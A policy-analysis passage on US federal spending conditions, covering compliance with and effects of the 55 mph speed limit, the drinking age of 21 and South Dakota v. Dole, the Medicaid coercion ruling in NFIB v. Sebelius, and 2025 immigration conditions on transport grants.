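Police could do little to raise the chance of a ticket. A Colonel Lambert told a committee of the Nevada Legislature in 1977 that the highway patrol had too few men to enforce the limit, so compliance had to be voluntary. Charles Hurley of the National Safety Council, which supported the limit, said in The Christian Science Monitor's *US drivers get heavy feet as more cars exceed 55 m.p.h. limit* (1982) that speeds had crept toward 60 as drivers noticed that police tolerated 5 mph over the limit. Driving at 60 saved nine minutes per 100 miles at almost no risk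 of a fine.

Some drivers did worry about tickets. According to Segal, one leading maker of radar detectors, which warn drivers of police radar, sold 400,000 of them in 1985, up 46 percent from the year before, at $245 to $295 each. Paying that much to avoid an expected cost of 20 cents a trip made sense only for people who drove a great deal, feared for their licence or insurance, or thought tickets far more likely than one in 500. The penalty led these drivers to buy detectors, but not necessarily to slow down.

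Christopher Curran, an economist at Emory University, made a preliminary estimate that the desire to save gasoline explained as much as half of drivers' compliance with the limit. Other analysts doubted that anyone could single out one factor. Speeds also did not track gasoline prices as a simple version of Curran's account would predict. Average interstate speeds fell between 1974 and 1976 and then rose steadily, reaching 57.9 mph in the federal report of 1982, although the price of gasoline had more than doubled since 1976.

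### Whether drivers rejected the rule

The 55 mph limit probably lost its legitimacy because Congress kept it long after the oil embargo had ended. The United States had accepted an emergency speed limit during the Second World War, when the federal government imposed a limit of 35 mph to save fuel and rubber. Some drivers ignored that limit, but it ended with the war in August 1945.

Officials openly criticised the limit. The Republican platform of 1980 called it counterproductive. *Ed Bobit's Publisher's Page*, a trade magazine column, reported that Raymond Barnhart, the head of the Federal Highway Administration, called it "a stinking law" in April 1981 (Bobit, 1981). Barnhart said he planned to enforce it but would not penalise states that cut their fines. Reagan asked for no federal money for enforcement, and Congress approved half of the previous year's amount. The American Automobile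 Association (AAA), the largest motoring club, supported the limit but published lists of places where police enforced it strictly.

Tyler's theory predicts that people will disobey a rule they see as illegitimate, but most Americans told pollsters they supported the 55 mph limit, even though many of the people in charge of it had doubts. Gallup found 73 percent in favour in 1974, 76 percent in 1982 and 66 percent in 1986. In a 1985 AAA survey, 72 percent wanted to keep the limit, and 55 percent opposed raising it even on rural interstates.

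Many supporters must have been breaking the limit. If drivers on Texas's rural interstates had held the same views as Gallup's 1986 sample, at least 48% of them would have both favoured the limit and exceeded it. This estimate is rough because Texans may have liked the limit less than other Americans did, and a roadside count gives extra weight to people who drive a lot.

Gallup also asked people how often they observed the limit themselves, and 17 percent said all the time, 54 percent most of the time, 20 percent not very often and 5 percent never. The combined 71 percent in the first two groups is hard to reconcile with the roadside counts. Some people probably overstated their compliance, and others may have counted driving 60 as observing the limit. In 1982 analysts told The Christian Science Monitor that most drivers treated the limit as a guide and often exceeded it, but by no more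 than 5 to 10 mph.

The polls measured approval rather than legitimacy. A driver can want slower traffic in general, and accept that Congress may set a limit, without feeling any duty to keep to 55 on an empty road. Changes in approval also don't explain the speeding. Approval was slightly higher in 1982 than in 1974, although speeds had been rising since 1976. It fell by ten points between 1982 and 1986, but by then most drivers on rural interstates were already exceeding the limit.

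In 1985 Texans faced the same Congress and the same national limit on every road, yet 82.2 percent exceeded 55 mph on rural interstates, against 61.6 percent on all roads. Road design and the time people can save on a fast road can explain that difference, but their opinion of Congress cannot. National opinion and the end of the emergency may still have contributed to the gradual rise in speeds on all roads. Nobody has separated their effect from those of weaker enforcement and, after 1981, cheaper gasoline.

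Drivers also seem to have followed the example of other drivers. After most states raised their limits in 1987, speeds also rose in the states that kept 55. Between 1986 and 1988, the 85th-percentile speed on rural interstates rose by 1.7 mph in those states, compared with 3.2 mph in the states that went to 65. One explanation is that motorists who had got used to driving at 65 elsewhere drove faster everywhere. The National Academies thought that police in the states that kept 55 might also have relaxed enforcement.

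Montana's experience suggests that many drivers will respect a limit that suits the road. After the 1995 repeal, the state had no numerical daytime limit for cars on its interstates and asked drivers only to be careful and prudent. In 1999 it set a limit of 75 mph. Anne McCartt of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by car insurers, later reported that the share of vehicles above 75 had fallen by 45 percent and the share above 80 by 85 percent. In 2006, 76 percent of vehicles on the state's rural interstates kept to the limit, compared with the 15 to 18 percent that kept to 55 in Texas and Connecticut. Other causes may have contributed to Montana's results, which come from comparing one state before and after a change.

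### Slower traffic and a little less fuel

The limit slowed drivers even when they broke it. Average speeds in 1974 were 7.4 mph lower than in 1973 on rural interstates, 3.6 mph lower on other main rural roads and 3.1 mph lower on secondary ones. Some of this was due to the fuel shortage, which gave people a reason to slow down regardless of the limit. The 1987 increase is a cleaner test because there was no shortage then. Raising the limit by 10 mph raised average speeds by about 3 to 4 mph, so the 55 limit had probably been holding speeds down by a similar amount.

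The compliance rate is an imperfect measure of how much the limit changed driving. A driver who went 62 mph instead of 66 because of the limit counts as a violator, while a driver on a back road who never wanted to exceed 50 counts as compliant.

The limit was originally meant to save fuel, but it saved little. The economist Glenn Blomquist estimated in 1984 that it had cut national fuel consumption by 0.2 to 1.0 percent. The Transportation Research Board's committee estimated the same year that it saved 167,000 barrels of petroleum a day. That was worth $2 billion a year but was less than 2 percent of highway fuel.

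A rough calculation shows why the fuel saving could not have been much larger. Air resistance rises with the square of speed, so slowing from 65.0 to 57.6 mph cuts it by about a fifth. If air resistance accounts for half of a car's fuel use at such speeds, the car burns about a tenth less. Rural interstates carried about a tenth of all traffic in 1973, so slower driving there saved about 1 percent of the total. Other roads add a little more, but drivers slowed less on them. Full compliance would have raised the saving only modestly.

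### Lives saved, and the hours they cost

Road deaths fell 16 percent, from 54,052 in 1973 to 45,196 in 1974. The committee credited the limit with 3,000 to 5,000 of the 8,856 fewer deaths, and estimated that by 1983 it was saving 2,000 to 4,000 lives a year. The committee attributed the lower figure in 1983 to weaker enforcement and to safer roads and cars.

There are two reasons to think the limit made driving safer. Slower cars hit things with less force, and cars travelling at similar speeds overtake each other less often, which makes collisions less likely. Speeds became more uniform in 1974, especially on interstates. The Transportation Research Board used both effects to explain the lives saved.

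The estimate can't be checked against states without the limit, because every state adopted it within about two months. A fuel shortage was also keeping people off the roads at the time. The committee had to judge how much of the drop in deaths came from less driving and how much from slower driving, and its range is wide for that reason. Stephen Moore of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in 1999 that the drop was a statistical anomaly that had disappeared by 1978. But traffic was growing, so total deaths could return to their old level even if each mile driven was safer. Alaska, New Hampshire and Wyoming had more deaths in each year from 1974 to 1976 than in 1973, though in states with so few people, a few bad crashes can produce such a result.

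Slower driving also took up about a billion hours of people's time a year, by the committee's estimate. That was 350,000 hours, or 40 years, for each life saved and serious injury avoided. The average victim would have lived another 41 years, so people spent about one extra year driving for each year of life saved. On rural interstates, the extra time per life saved was about four times as high as on other roads. *Benefits and costs of the 55 mph speed limit*, a later article that completed the committee's calculations, also found a much higher cost per life saved on rural interstates, over a range of plausible values for people's time. Drivers were least willing to obey the limit on these roads, where it did the least good for the extra time spent driving.

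### The dispute over 65 mph

The partial repeal of 1987 gave researchers the comparison they had lacked in 1974, because 40 states raised the limit on rural interstates and the rest kept it at 55 mph. Most studies found more deaths on the roads with the higher limit. Steven Garber and John Graham modelled monthly deaths in each of the 40 states and found a median increase of 15 percent. Researchers at the Insurance Institute estimated an increase of 19 percent after adjusting for extra traffic and the number of people in each car, and 29 percent without those adjustments.

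In *Did the 65 mph Speed Limit Save Lives?*, the economists Lave and Elias (1994) objected that these studies looked only at the roads where the limit had changed. They argued that a higher limit on rural interstates could make other roads safer, because police who no longer had to produce good speed readings could patrol more dangerous roads, and drivers might leave those roads for the faster interstates.

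They had some evidence for both. Police had been spending 29 percent of their patrol hours on rural interstates, which accounted for only 9 percent of deaths. The International Association of Chiefs of Police told Congress in 1990 that states with satisfactory speed figures had often achieved them by neglecting drunk driving. If so, the federal speed test did harm even in states that met it. After 1987, traffic on rural interstates in the 65 mph states grew 1.73 times as fast as traffic overall.

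Lave and Elias therefore measured deaths per mile driven on all of a state's roads. Between 1986 and 1988 this rate fell by 6.15 percent in the states that had raised the limit and by 2.62 percent in those that had not. They reran Garber and Graham's model with the statewide rate as the outcome, and estimated that the higher limit had cut the rate by 3.4 to 5.1 percent. As a check, they tested the states that had kept 55 as if their limits had changed in June 1987, and found no general fall in deaths that might have accounted for the estimated effect.

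Adrian Lund and William Rauch of the Insurance Institute replied that rural interstates account for so few deaths that an increase there might not show up in statewide figures. The arithmetic supports them, since an increase of 15 to 19 percent on roads with 9 percent of the deaths adds less than 2 percent to the total. But this explains only why a statewide study could miss an increase, not why Lave and Elias found a decrease.

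The decrease they found has other problems. The states that kept 55 were mostly crowded eastern ones, so they are a poor match for the rest. The model also attributes a fall of about a quarter in Arizona's death rate to the higher limit. That is far more than a change on a small part of the state's roads could plausibly produce, so the model was probably capturing the effect of something else. Patrick McCarthy's 1994 study, which compared California counties, found a result in between. Crashes increased in counties where the limit had risen, but safety did not worsen statewide.

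The studies of rural interstates give good reason to believe that deaths rose there under the higher limit. Whether it saved lives elsewhere is much less certain, because the estimates depend on small changes in large totals and on traffic counts of uneven quality.

### After repeal

States raised their limits at different times and by different amounts after 1995, which let researchers estimate the effect of repeal. In *Long-term effects of repealing the national maximum speed limit*, Friedman, Hedeker and Richter (2009) attributed a 3.2 percent increase in road deaths from 1995 to 2005, about 12,500 deaths, to higher limits. The increase was 9 percent on rural interstates and 4 percent on urban ones. Friedman said in UIC Today's *Higher Speed Limits Cost Lives* that earlier studies had covered only selected states, while this one left out only Hawaii, Massachusetts and the District of Columbia.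 The study is weaker on rural interstates because every state had raised its limits on those roads, leaving no unchanged state for comparison.

*The effects of higher speed limits on traffic fatalities* (Farmer, 2019), an Insurance Institute study, modelled each state's death rate over 25 years, allowing for the general decline over time, unemployment, the share of young drivers and seat belt use. Each 5 mph increase in a state's top limit was associated with 8.5 percent more deaths per mile on interstates and freeways and 2.8 percent more on other roads. By this estimate, 36,760 fewer people would have died between 1993 and 2017 if the limits had not risen.

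The freeway result is more convincing than the total. Farmer's model uses the highest limit on any road in a state, which is normally a freeway limit, yet 23,122 of the extra deaths were on other roads. Faster freeway driving may carry over to those roads, or states that raised their top limit may also have raised lower ones. Those states may also have differed from others in road improvements and safety campaigns, which Farmer could not measure.

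## The drinking age of 21: a similar condition that lasted

In 1984, ten years into the 55 mph limit, Congress attached another safety rule to highway money. A state that let people under 21 buy alcohol would lose part of its grants. Every state had adopted a drinking age of 21 by July 1988, and all still have it, three decades after Congress repealed the speed limit. Yet more than a quarter of Americans aged 18 to 20 drink in a given month.

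### A small penalty with deadlines

Most states set the drinking age at 21 when Prohibition ended in 1933. Thirty of them lowered it between 1970 and 1976, around the time 18-year-olds got the vote (Miron and Tetelbaum, *Does the Minimum Legal Drinking Age Save Lives?*, 2009). Studies soon reported more crashes among young drivers in those states. Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD) began in 1980 and lobbied heavily, and a presidential commission, the American Medical Association and the National Safety Council all backed a higher age.

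A law of January 1983 only "strongly encourages" states to ban alcohol sales to people under 21. On July 17, 1984, President Reagan signed a law that tied highway money to the drinking age. Under the original terms, given in the notes to the U.S. Code's *National minimum drinking age* (2024), a state that still allowed purchase or public possession under 21 would lose 5 percent of its main highway grants on October 1, 1986, and 10 percent a year later. The law scheduled no penalties after that, and a state that complied late would get its money back.

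In April 1986 Congress made the 10 percent cut annual and barred states from recovering money withheld after September 30, 1988. It also let states exempt anyone who could already drink legally when the new age took effect. Since fiscal 2012 the cut has been 8 percent.

| When states moved to 21 | What they faced at the end of the period | States |
|---|---|---|
| By July 1984 | No penalty yet | 20, of which 12 had kept 21 since 1945 or earlier |
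| August 1984 to October 1986 | 5 percent cut | 23, and the District of Columbia |
| November 1986 to September 1987 | 10 percent cut | Colorado, Idaho, Louisiana, Montana, Ohio |
| October 1987 to September 1988 | Cuts became unrecoverable | South Dakota, Wyoming |

In Miron and Tetelbaum's list, the adoption dates cluster around the deadlines. Eight states changed their drinking age in September or October 1986. Wyoming, the last to change, did so less than three months before the cuts became permanent. States had adopted the 55 mph limit much faster, but they then faced a far larger penalty and a fuel shortage.

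Many of the later states raised their drinking age to 21 grudgingly. Colorado, Iowa, Louisiana, Montana, South Dakota, Texas and West Virginia provided for repeal if the courts struck down the federal law. Texas and Kansas allowed the lower drinking age to return once the federal penalties expired. The original schedule ended the penalties after two years, but the 1986 amendment made them permanent.

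The condition applied only to what state law allowed. Congress did not require states to measure underage drinking, make a given number of arrests or certify that they were enforcing the drinking age. This left states and federal officials much less to argue about than the speed test had.

### The five tests in *South Dakota v. Dole*

South Dakota, which let 19-year-olds buy beer of up to 3.2 percent alcohol, sued. It argued that the condition exceeded Congress's spending power and violated the Twenty-First Amendment, which ended Prohibition and left the regulation of alcohol to the states. In June 1987 the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 against the state. Congress had only offered money, so the question was whether that offer was lawful. Chief Justice William Rehnquist's opinion, abridged in Teaching American History's *South Dakota v. Dole*, did not decide whether Congress could set a drinking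 age directly.

Federal spending must serve the general welfare, and courts defer heavily to Congress on what that means. Congress had found that differences in state drinking ages gave young people a reason to combine drinking with driving, and that states could not solve the problem separately. The Court thought a national age was a reasonable response.

A condition must also be clear enough for a state to know what it is agreeing to. South Dakota did not seriously dispute that this one was, and Rehnquist wrote that it "could not be more clearly stated by Congress". The statute specified an age, two prohibited acts and the percentage of highway funds to be withheld.

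The Court held that the condition was related to highway funding because one of the main purposes of that money is safe interstate travel. The presidential commission had found that young people were driving to neighbouring states with lower drinking ages to drink, then driving home. Different drinking ages therefore undermined the purpose of the grants, even though the condition had no bearing on how states built roads.

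Another constitutional rule may bar a funding condition, which lawyers call an independent constitutional bar. South Dakota argued that the Twenty-First Amendment was one. The Congressional Research Service explains that the Court read this limit more narrowly, to mean that Congress may not use money to induce a state to do something unconstitutional, such as inflicting cruel and unusual punishment on prisoners. A state that raises its own drinking age violates nobody's constitutional rights, so the amendment did not bar the condition.

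The last test was whether the condition coerced the states. South Dakota argued that it did, because so many states had complied. Rehnquist replied that a condition does not become unconstitutional because it succeeds. He called the coercion argument "more rhetoric than fact", since a state that refused would lose only 5 percent of certain highway grants.

That 5 percent came to less than half of one percent of South Dakota's budget. The Court gave that figure in a 2012 Medicaid case, the first in which it found a threat to withhold funds coercive. The full grants would have been twenty times as much, up to a tenth of the budget. The Court might therefore have seen the speed limit, which put nearly all of a state's highway money at risk, quite differently from the drinking age.

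### O'Connor's dissent

In *South Dakota v. Dole*, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor (1987) accepted the majority's list of limits and agreed that the condition was clear and served the general welfare, but she did not think it was related closely enough to its purpose. If the aim was to stop drunk driving, she wrote, the rule covered too much, because it stopped teenagers from drinking even when they were not about to drive. She also thought it covered too little, since a senator she quoted had said that 84 percent of highway deaths involving alcohol occurred among people over 21.

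Her larger worry was that almost anything affects highways somehow. She argued that, by the majority's reasoning, Congress could require a state to move its capital to get highway money, either because government offices should be near an interstate or because traffic to them could crowd one.

O'Connor proposed a firmer line, taken from a brief by the National Conference of State Legislatures. Under it, a requirement about how a state spends the money is a condition on the grant. Any other requirement is a regulation, and Congress needs some other power to impose it. Congress could require that a highway it paid for be safe, but a rule about who may buy beer did not concern how states spent highway money. In her view, the Twenty-First Amendment also kept Congress from imposing that rule through its power over commerce.

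The speed limit would probably have survived O'Connor's test. Like the drinking age, it went beyond how states spent their grants, but the Ninth Circuit held two years later that Congress could regulate speeds on interstate highways directly. Her test would mainly have affected conditions in fields where Congress has no other power, which is where spending conditions are most useful.

The majority's argument about state borders is stronger than O'Connor acknowledged. Miron and Tetelbaum, critics of the federal law, cite a 2008 study by Michael Lovenheim and Joel Slemrod, which found that deaths rose near places with a lower drinking age. This supports a uniform drinking age, although 19 would have removed the differences between states just as well as 21.

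O'Connor's view of relatedness has not prevailed. The Congressional Research Service's *Medicaid and Federal Grant Conditions After NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012) describes the relatedness test in *Dole* as lenient, since the grants and the condition only had to share the general goal of transport safety. The Supreme Court has never struck down a spending condition for lack of relatedness.

### How many people obey the drinking age

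In the 2025 federal drug survey, 28 percent of people aged 18 to 20 and 11 percent of those aged 16 and 17 said they currently drank alcohol, according to *Statistics on Underage Drinking* from the Foundation for Advancing Alcohol Responsibility, a charity that distillers fund. Drinking in the past month fell between 2021 and 2025 among both 12-to-17-year-olds and 18-to-25-year-olds, according to *Release of the 2025 National Survey on Drug Use and Health* (2026) from SAMHSA, the federal agency that runs the survey. The drinking age did not change in those years, so something else must explain the fall.

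The 28 percent is not a violation rate. Congress's condition covers buying alcohol and possessing it in public, and a 19-year-old who drinks wine at a parent's table may be breaking no law. Some of the other 72 percent would not have drunk even without the law, and others may have hidden illegal drinking from the interviewer.

The economists Christopher Carpenter and Carlos Dobkin used a better way to measure the law's effect. People just under 21 are much like people just over 21, except that the older group can legally buy alcohol, so a sudden jump in drinking at 21 is probably due to the law. Carpenter and Dobkin (2009) found that the number of recent drinking days rose by 21 percent at that age. There were 100 drinking days just before the birthday for every 121 just after it, so the law was preventing about 17 percent of drinking days, and the other 83 percent took place despite it.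 These shares could be different for 18-year-olds, who are further from 21 and may have fewer friends who can buy for them.

The public health researchers Toomey, Rosenfeld and Wagenaar described the same weakness in *The Minimum Legal Drinking Age* (1996). They wrote that people under 21 could easily get alcohol from many sources, and recommended more enforcement and stronger deterrents for the adults who sold or gave it to them.

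Even a modest reduction in drinking appears to save lives. Carpenter and Dobkin found that the death rate jumped by 9 percent at 21, mainly because of car crashes, suicides and deaths directly related to alcohol. Their later study, *The Minimum Legal Drinking Age and Morbidity in the United States* (2017), found that emergency department visits also rose at 21, by 71 per 10,000 people a year, and hospital admissions by 8.

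In 2011 the two economists combined this kind of evidence with the record of states that changed their drinking ages in the 1970s and 1980s. *The Case Against Reducing the Drinking Age* (2011), a post on the blog Conversable Economist, whose writer had been inclined to favour 18, reports their estimate that lowering the age to 18 would cause about eight more deaths a year for every 100,000 young adults affected. Roughly four million Americans are at each of the three ages affected, so that is about 1,000 more deaths a year. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, estimated that the drinking age of 21 had prevented 21,887 traffic deaths through 2002.

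### Willing states and pressured states

Miron and Tetelbaum disputed the estimates of lives saved on the roads. They began with a 1999 study by the economist Thomas Dee, who had compared traffic deaths among 18-to-20-year-olds within each state before and after it changed its drinking age. Dee controlled for national year-to-year changes, each state's own trend, and factors such as unemployment and beer taxes. He found that raising the drinking age to 21 cut deaths by at least 9 percent.

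The two critics reproduced this result, then extended the data to every state from 1976 to 2005 and added controls for miles driven and stricter drunk-driving laws. The estimated cut was still about 8 percent. They then ran the same model on smaller groups of states.

| States included | Estimated change in deaths at ages 18 to 20 | Distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| All | −8% | Yes |
| Those that adopted 21 in 1984 or later | −6% | No |
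| Those that adopted 21 in 1985 or later | −1% | No |
| All except Illinois, Maryland, Michigan and New Jersey | −3.5% | No |

The benefit seemed to come from states that had raised the age before federal funding depended on it. In the states that acted by 1983, deaths fell by about 17 percent in the year of the change, although most of that drop had disappeared within two years. In the states that adopted 21 in 1985 or later, deaths were about 10 percent higher one to two years afterwards. In surveys of high school seniors, a drinking age of 18 was associated with clearly more drinking in the early states, but in the later states the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance.

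This is the most direct evidence available on whether a rule works as well when funding pushes a state to adopt it as when the state already wants it. It suggests that the rule did less in the states that needed a push, but the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. The estimate for states that adopted the rule in 1985 or later has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so the true effect could be anywhere from an 8 percent cut, the same as the model's estimate for the whole country, to a 6 percent rise.

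The state-by-state results are mixed too. Deaths fell by a statistically clear amount in six states. Of these, Maryland, New Jersey and Oklahoma had raised their drinking age before the federal law, Rhode Island did so in the month Reagan signed it, and Connecticut and North Carolina did so afterwards. All four states where deaths clearly rose (Hawaii, Kansas, Montana and South Carolina) were late adopters.

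There are reasons to doubt that the higher age caused those increases. Deaths in the pressured states were already rising before they changed their laws, so the model's estimates may reflect that trend. The exemption for existing drinkers could also have delayed the effect. In states that used it, people aged 18 to 20 who could already buy alcohol legally could continue to do so, so the new age would have taken up to three years to cover everyone under 21.

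Miron and Tetelbaum also estimated that a higher drinking age raised deaths among drivers aged 17 and under by about 9 percent, although none of them could drink legally before or after the change. They suggest that police had less time to watch younger teenagers. Another explanation, which they credit to an anonymous reviewer, is that a 17-year-old may be willing to obey the law for one more year but not for four. If so, raising the age made some teenagers whom the law already covered less willing to obey it. But because these drivers' legal position did not change, the large effect may also mean that the model was measuring something other than the effect of the drinking age.

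Carpenter and Dobkin's findings answer part of the criticism because they do not depend on what happened in the 1980s. They indicate that the law was still reducing drinking and deaths decades later. Miron and Tetelbaum had already objected to an earlier version, arguing that deaths might jump at whatever age people first got easy access to alcohol, so a higher age would only postpone some deaths. In 2011, Carpenter and Dobkin added evidence from states that had changed their drinking ages, which partly answers this objection. A national jump in deaths at 21 also cannot show whether the law works as well in Wyoming as in Michigan.

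Even if Miron and Tetelbaum are right about the pattern, its cause is uncertain. States that acted on their own may have enforced the new age harder than states that only wanted the money, or they may have been taking other measures against drunk driving at the same time. If the second explanation is right, the drinking age did little anywhere and the other measures saved the lives. Either way, the federal government could use funding to get the law passed, but it did not get the effort that accompanied the law in the willing states.

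### Why 21 outlasted 55

Public approval does not explain why the drinking age lasted and the 55 mph limit did not. The public supported a higher drinking age in 1984, according to *In This Issue* (1996), an introduction to articles on alcohol policy. But two-thirds of Americans still favoured the 55 mph limit in 1986, months before Congress began to dismantle it. Organised support does not explain the difference either, since MADD and the National Safety Council campaigned for both rules.

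The two rules differed more in who had to obey them. The speed limit applied to nearly every adult, including legislators, and added about a billion hours a year to drivers' travel time. The drinking age requires almost nothing of people over 21 beyond showing identification, so most of its supporters don't have to give anything up, whereas supporters of the 55 mph limit had to slow down themselves on every long drive.

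People aged 18 to 20 can vote, but they are a small group, and each member ages out within three years. Waiting is easier than campaigning for a change that would probably come too late to help them. The exemption for existing drinkers spared the people who would have had the strongest grievance, because they would have lost a right they were already using. The best-known challenge, the Amethyst Initiative, came from people the rule did not bind. More than 100 college presidents and other officials signed it, calling for a fresh look at the age of 21 and arguing that it made young people's drinking more dangerous (Carpenter and Dobkin, 2011, *The Minimum Legal Drinking Age and Public Health*).

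Enforcement is also easier, because states can act against the businesses that sell alcohol, and inspecting licensed shops and bars is far easier than watching every car. Suppose a shop makes $2 on a sale to a 19-year-old, and one such sale in 1,000 leads to a licence suspension that costs it $5,000. The expected penalty is $5, more than twice the gain. The driver in the earlier example, who went 65 on the interstate, faced an expected penalty of 20 cents for saving time worth $1.68. Penalties on sellers do not deter an older friend who buys the beer, which helps explain why so much underage drinking goes on.

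Low compliance with the drinking age also does not cause conflict between the states and Washington. Under the speed test, a high violation rate put a state's grants at risk, while no state has to count its underage drinkers to keep its highway money. But a state that lowered its drinking age would lose 8 percent of the affected grants every year and could never get the money back.

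## Medicaid and immigration conditions: where courts stopped the federal government

South Dakota risked less than half of one percent of its budget by letting 19-year-olds buy beer. Under the Affordable Care Act of 2010, a state that refused to expand Medicaid stood to lose more than 10 percent. In 2012 the Supreme Court ruled that this threat was coercive. It has never struck down another spending condition on that ground. Most of the immigration conditions that federal agencies added to grants in 2025 failed instead because Congress had never authorised them.

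### All of Medicaid at stake

Medicaid pays for medical care for people with low incomes. The federal government and the states share the cost, and every state takes part, although none has to. Before 2010 the law required states to cover certain groups, such as pregnant women and young children below an income line, and many states left out adults without children. The Affordable Care Act required states to cover nearly all adults under 65 with incomes up to 133 percent of the federal poverty level, starting in 2014. Federal forecasters expected about 16 million more people to enrol by the end of the decade. They estimated the extra cost by 2020 at $434 billion for the federal government and at least $20 billion for the states.

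The federal government would pay the full cost of covering the new enrollees through 2016 and at least 90 percent after that. But a state that declined could lose all its federal Medicaid money, including the payments for patients it already covered. Education Next's *Can Carrots Become Sticks?* reports that Medicaid took up more than 20 percent of the average state's budget, and that federal grants covered between 50 and 83 percent of what each state spent on it. For a state that spent a fifth of its budget on Medicaid, the federal share was 10 to 17 percent of the budget.

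Twenty-six states challenged the law in *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (*NFIB*, 2012). They lost this point in the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The judges noted that Congress had from the start reserved the right to change Medicaid, that the federal government would pay nearly all the cost, that states had almost four years to decide, and that the health department could withhold only part of a state's money.

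### Why seven justices called it compulsion

Seven of the nine justices disagreed, in two separate opinions. Lower courts follow the narrower opinion, which Chief Justice John Roberts wrote and Justices Stephen Breyer and Elena Kagan joined.

Roberts accepted that Congress may set conditions on how a state spends a grant and may withhold the grant if the state breaks them. He thought the Medicaid threat was different because Congress was using the money for one programme to make states adopt another. In his view the expansion was a new programme despite its name. The original Medicaid covered four groups of needy people: the disabled, the blind, the elderly and families with dependent children. The expansion covered everybody under 65 with an income below a set limit, as part of a national plan for universal insurance. Congress had also given the new group its own funding formula and a smaller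 package of benefits. Roberts reasoned that a state joining the old programme could not have foreseen this, so the clause allowing Congress to "alter, amend, or repeal" the law did not cover it.

The size of the threatened loss then decided the question. South Dakota could have kept its drinking age and accepted the loss, but Roberts wrote that threatening a state with the loss of over 10 percent of its budget was a "gun to the head". He declined to say where between half of one percent and 10 percent a threatened loss becomes coercive. He also held that the cost of complying is irrelevant, because "your money or your life" is coercive whether the victim has one dollar or $500.

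Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented on this point, arguing that the expansion was plainly part of Medicaid, which Congress had amended more than 50 times since 1965. Changes between 1988 and 1990 had added millions of pregnant women and children, and many of the earlier amendments had also put all of a state's Medicaid money at risk if it refused them. Roberts replied that the 1988 to 1990 changes stayed within one of the original groups, needy families with children. Ginsburg also argued that Congress could have repealed Medicaid and enacted a larger version in its place.

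That last objection is hard to answer on Roberts's terms. Nothing in his opinion clearly forbids Congress from repealing Medicaid and then offering the expanded program, which would have left each state with the same choice of expanded Medicaid or none. The difference is mainly political, because members of Congress would have had to vote to end coverage for existing patients, and voters would have known who was responsible.

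The Court kept the Medicaid expansion but barred the federal government from withdrawing existing Medicaid funds from states that declined it. Those states would lose only the new money, so joining became voluntary. The justices relied on a clause in the Medicaid law that preserves the rest of the statute if one part is held invalid, and on their belief that Congress would still have wanted the expansion.

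### What states did once they could refuse

By April 2025, 40 states and the District of Columbia had accepted the offer, according to *5 Key Facts About Medicaid Expansion* (2025), a brief from the health policy research organisation KFF. Twenty-seven did so in 2014 and the other 14 later. Of the 41, 21 voted for Donald Trump in 2024 and 20 for Kamala Harris.

The other ten states still had not joined in July 2026. An estimated 1.2 million adults there had no insurance because they earned too much for their state's Medicaid programme and too little for federal insurance subsidies (Becker's, *1.2 million adults in states without expanded Medicaid fall into coverage gap*). The offer has also become less attractive. Newly joining states used to get an extra five percentage points of federal Medicaid funding for two years, but that ended in 2026 (Becker's, *7 Medicaid expansion updates in 2026*,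 2026).

The Medicaid expansion spread far more slowly than the speed limit had. The federal government offered to pay at least 90% of the cost, but just over half the states joined in the first year, and four-fifths had joined after 11 years. The states that joined could have refused, and some of them put the question to voters. In December 2025, a panel of lawmakers in Idaho, where voters had approved the expansion, suggested repealing it, but the Republican governor said he did not favour pulling back.

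### How far the coercion limit reaches

Courts have rarely used *NFIB* to block other funding conditions. The Congressional Research Service predicted this in 2012, because hardly any other federal programme gives states as much money as Medicaid. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit could say only that the line between pressure and coercion lies somewhere between the drinking-age case and the Medicaid case.

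Lower courts now ask whether the condition changes an existing programme in kind or only in degree, whether it threatens money for something else, and how much of the recipient's budget is at risk. The answer to the last question depends on whose budget the court considers. In 2020 the Fifth Circuit held that Louisiana State University faced only mild pressure when it stood to lose just under 10 percent of its funding. In *NFIB*, the Supreme Court had found the Medicaid threat coercive when a similar share of a whole state's budget was at risk. In 2025 a federal judge in California found that the conditions facing a public university had much in common with the one in *NFIB*. The university got more than half its research money and nearly a third of its operating budget from the federal government.

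Private recipients have even less protection. Nursing homes argued that they depended too heavily on Medicare and Medicaid to refuse new rules on arbitration agreements with residents. A trial judge answered that private businesses always take part in those programmes voluntarily. The appeals court did not need to decide the point but seemed to agree.

### The immigration condition on transport grants

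In early 2025 the US Department of Transportation (DOT) began adding a term to its grant agreements that required recipients to cooperate with federal officials in enforcing federal law, "including cooperating with and not impeding" Immigration and Customs Enforcement. Congress had passed no statute making this a condition of highway, transit or airport money.

Twenty states sued in Rhode Island in May 2025. Chief Judge John McConnell blocked the condition in June, writing that the states stood to lose billions of dollars and their right to decide how to use their own police, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Blocked From Linking Transportation Grants to Immigration* (2025). On November 4 he ruled for the states on three grounds, which the law firm Kaplan Kirsch set out the same day:

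- DOT had no authority from Congress to impose the condition.
- The department had violated the Administrative Procedure Act, under which courts set aside arbitrary decisions by agencies.
- The condition violated the Spending Clause, the part of the Constitution from which Congress gets its power to spend.

The U.S. Department of Transportation acknowledged in a notice that the judge had ordered the condition removed from every grant agreement it administers, including those with recipients that had not sued. The judge also permanently barred the department from enforcing the condition against the states in the case.

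He wrote that if Congress had wanted to tie transport money to immigration enforcement, "it could certainly have attempted to do so" (quoted in FreightWaves, *Judge rejects DOT's immigration enforcement tie*). He also called the condition "obviously unrelated" to the purpose of the grants, so a statute imposing it might have failed too. But no court has yet had to decide that, and the relatedness test is lenient.

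The government appealed on January 2, 2026, and the First Circuit dismissed the case three weeks later, before any judges ruled on the appeal, according to *DOT Terms and Conditions*, a case history from the Department of Justice of Oregon, one of the states that sued. The government had requested the dismissal and gave no reason in its motion. The November ruling therefore stands, but it does not bind other courts as an appeals decision would.

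### Conditions that agencies write themselves

The fullest appeals ruling on the 2025 conditions came from the Ninth Circuit in August 2026. Thirty-one cities, counties and local agencies had sued DOT and the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) over conditions added to grants already awarded, with billions of dollars at risk. The government did not contest the order blocking DOT's immigration condition. It defended the other conditions and mostly lost, two to one. The ruling only decides which conditions stay blocked while the case continues.

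Writing for the majority in *County of King v. Turner* (2026), McKeown looked for a statute authorizing each condition, because the power to attach conditions belongs to Congress.

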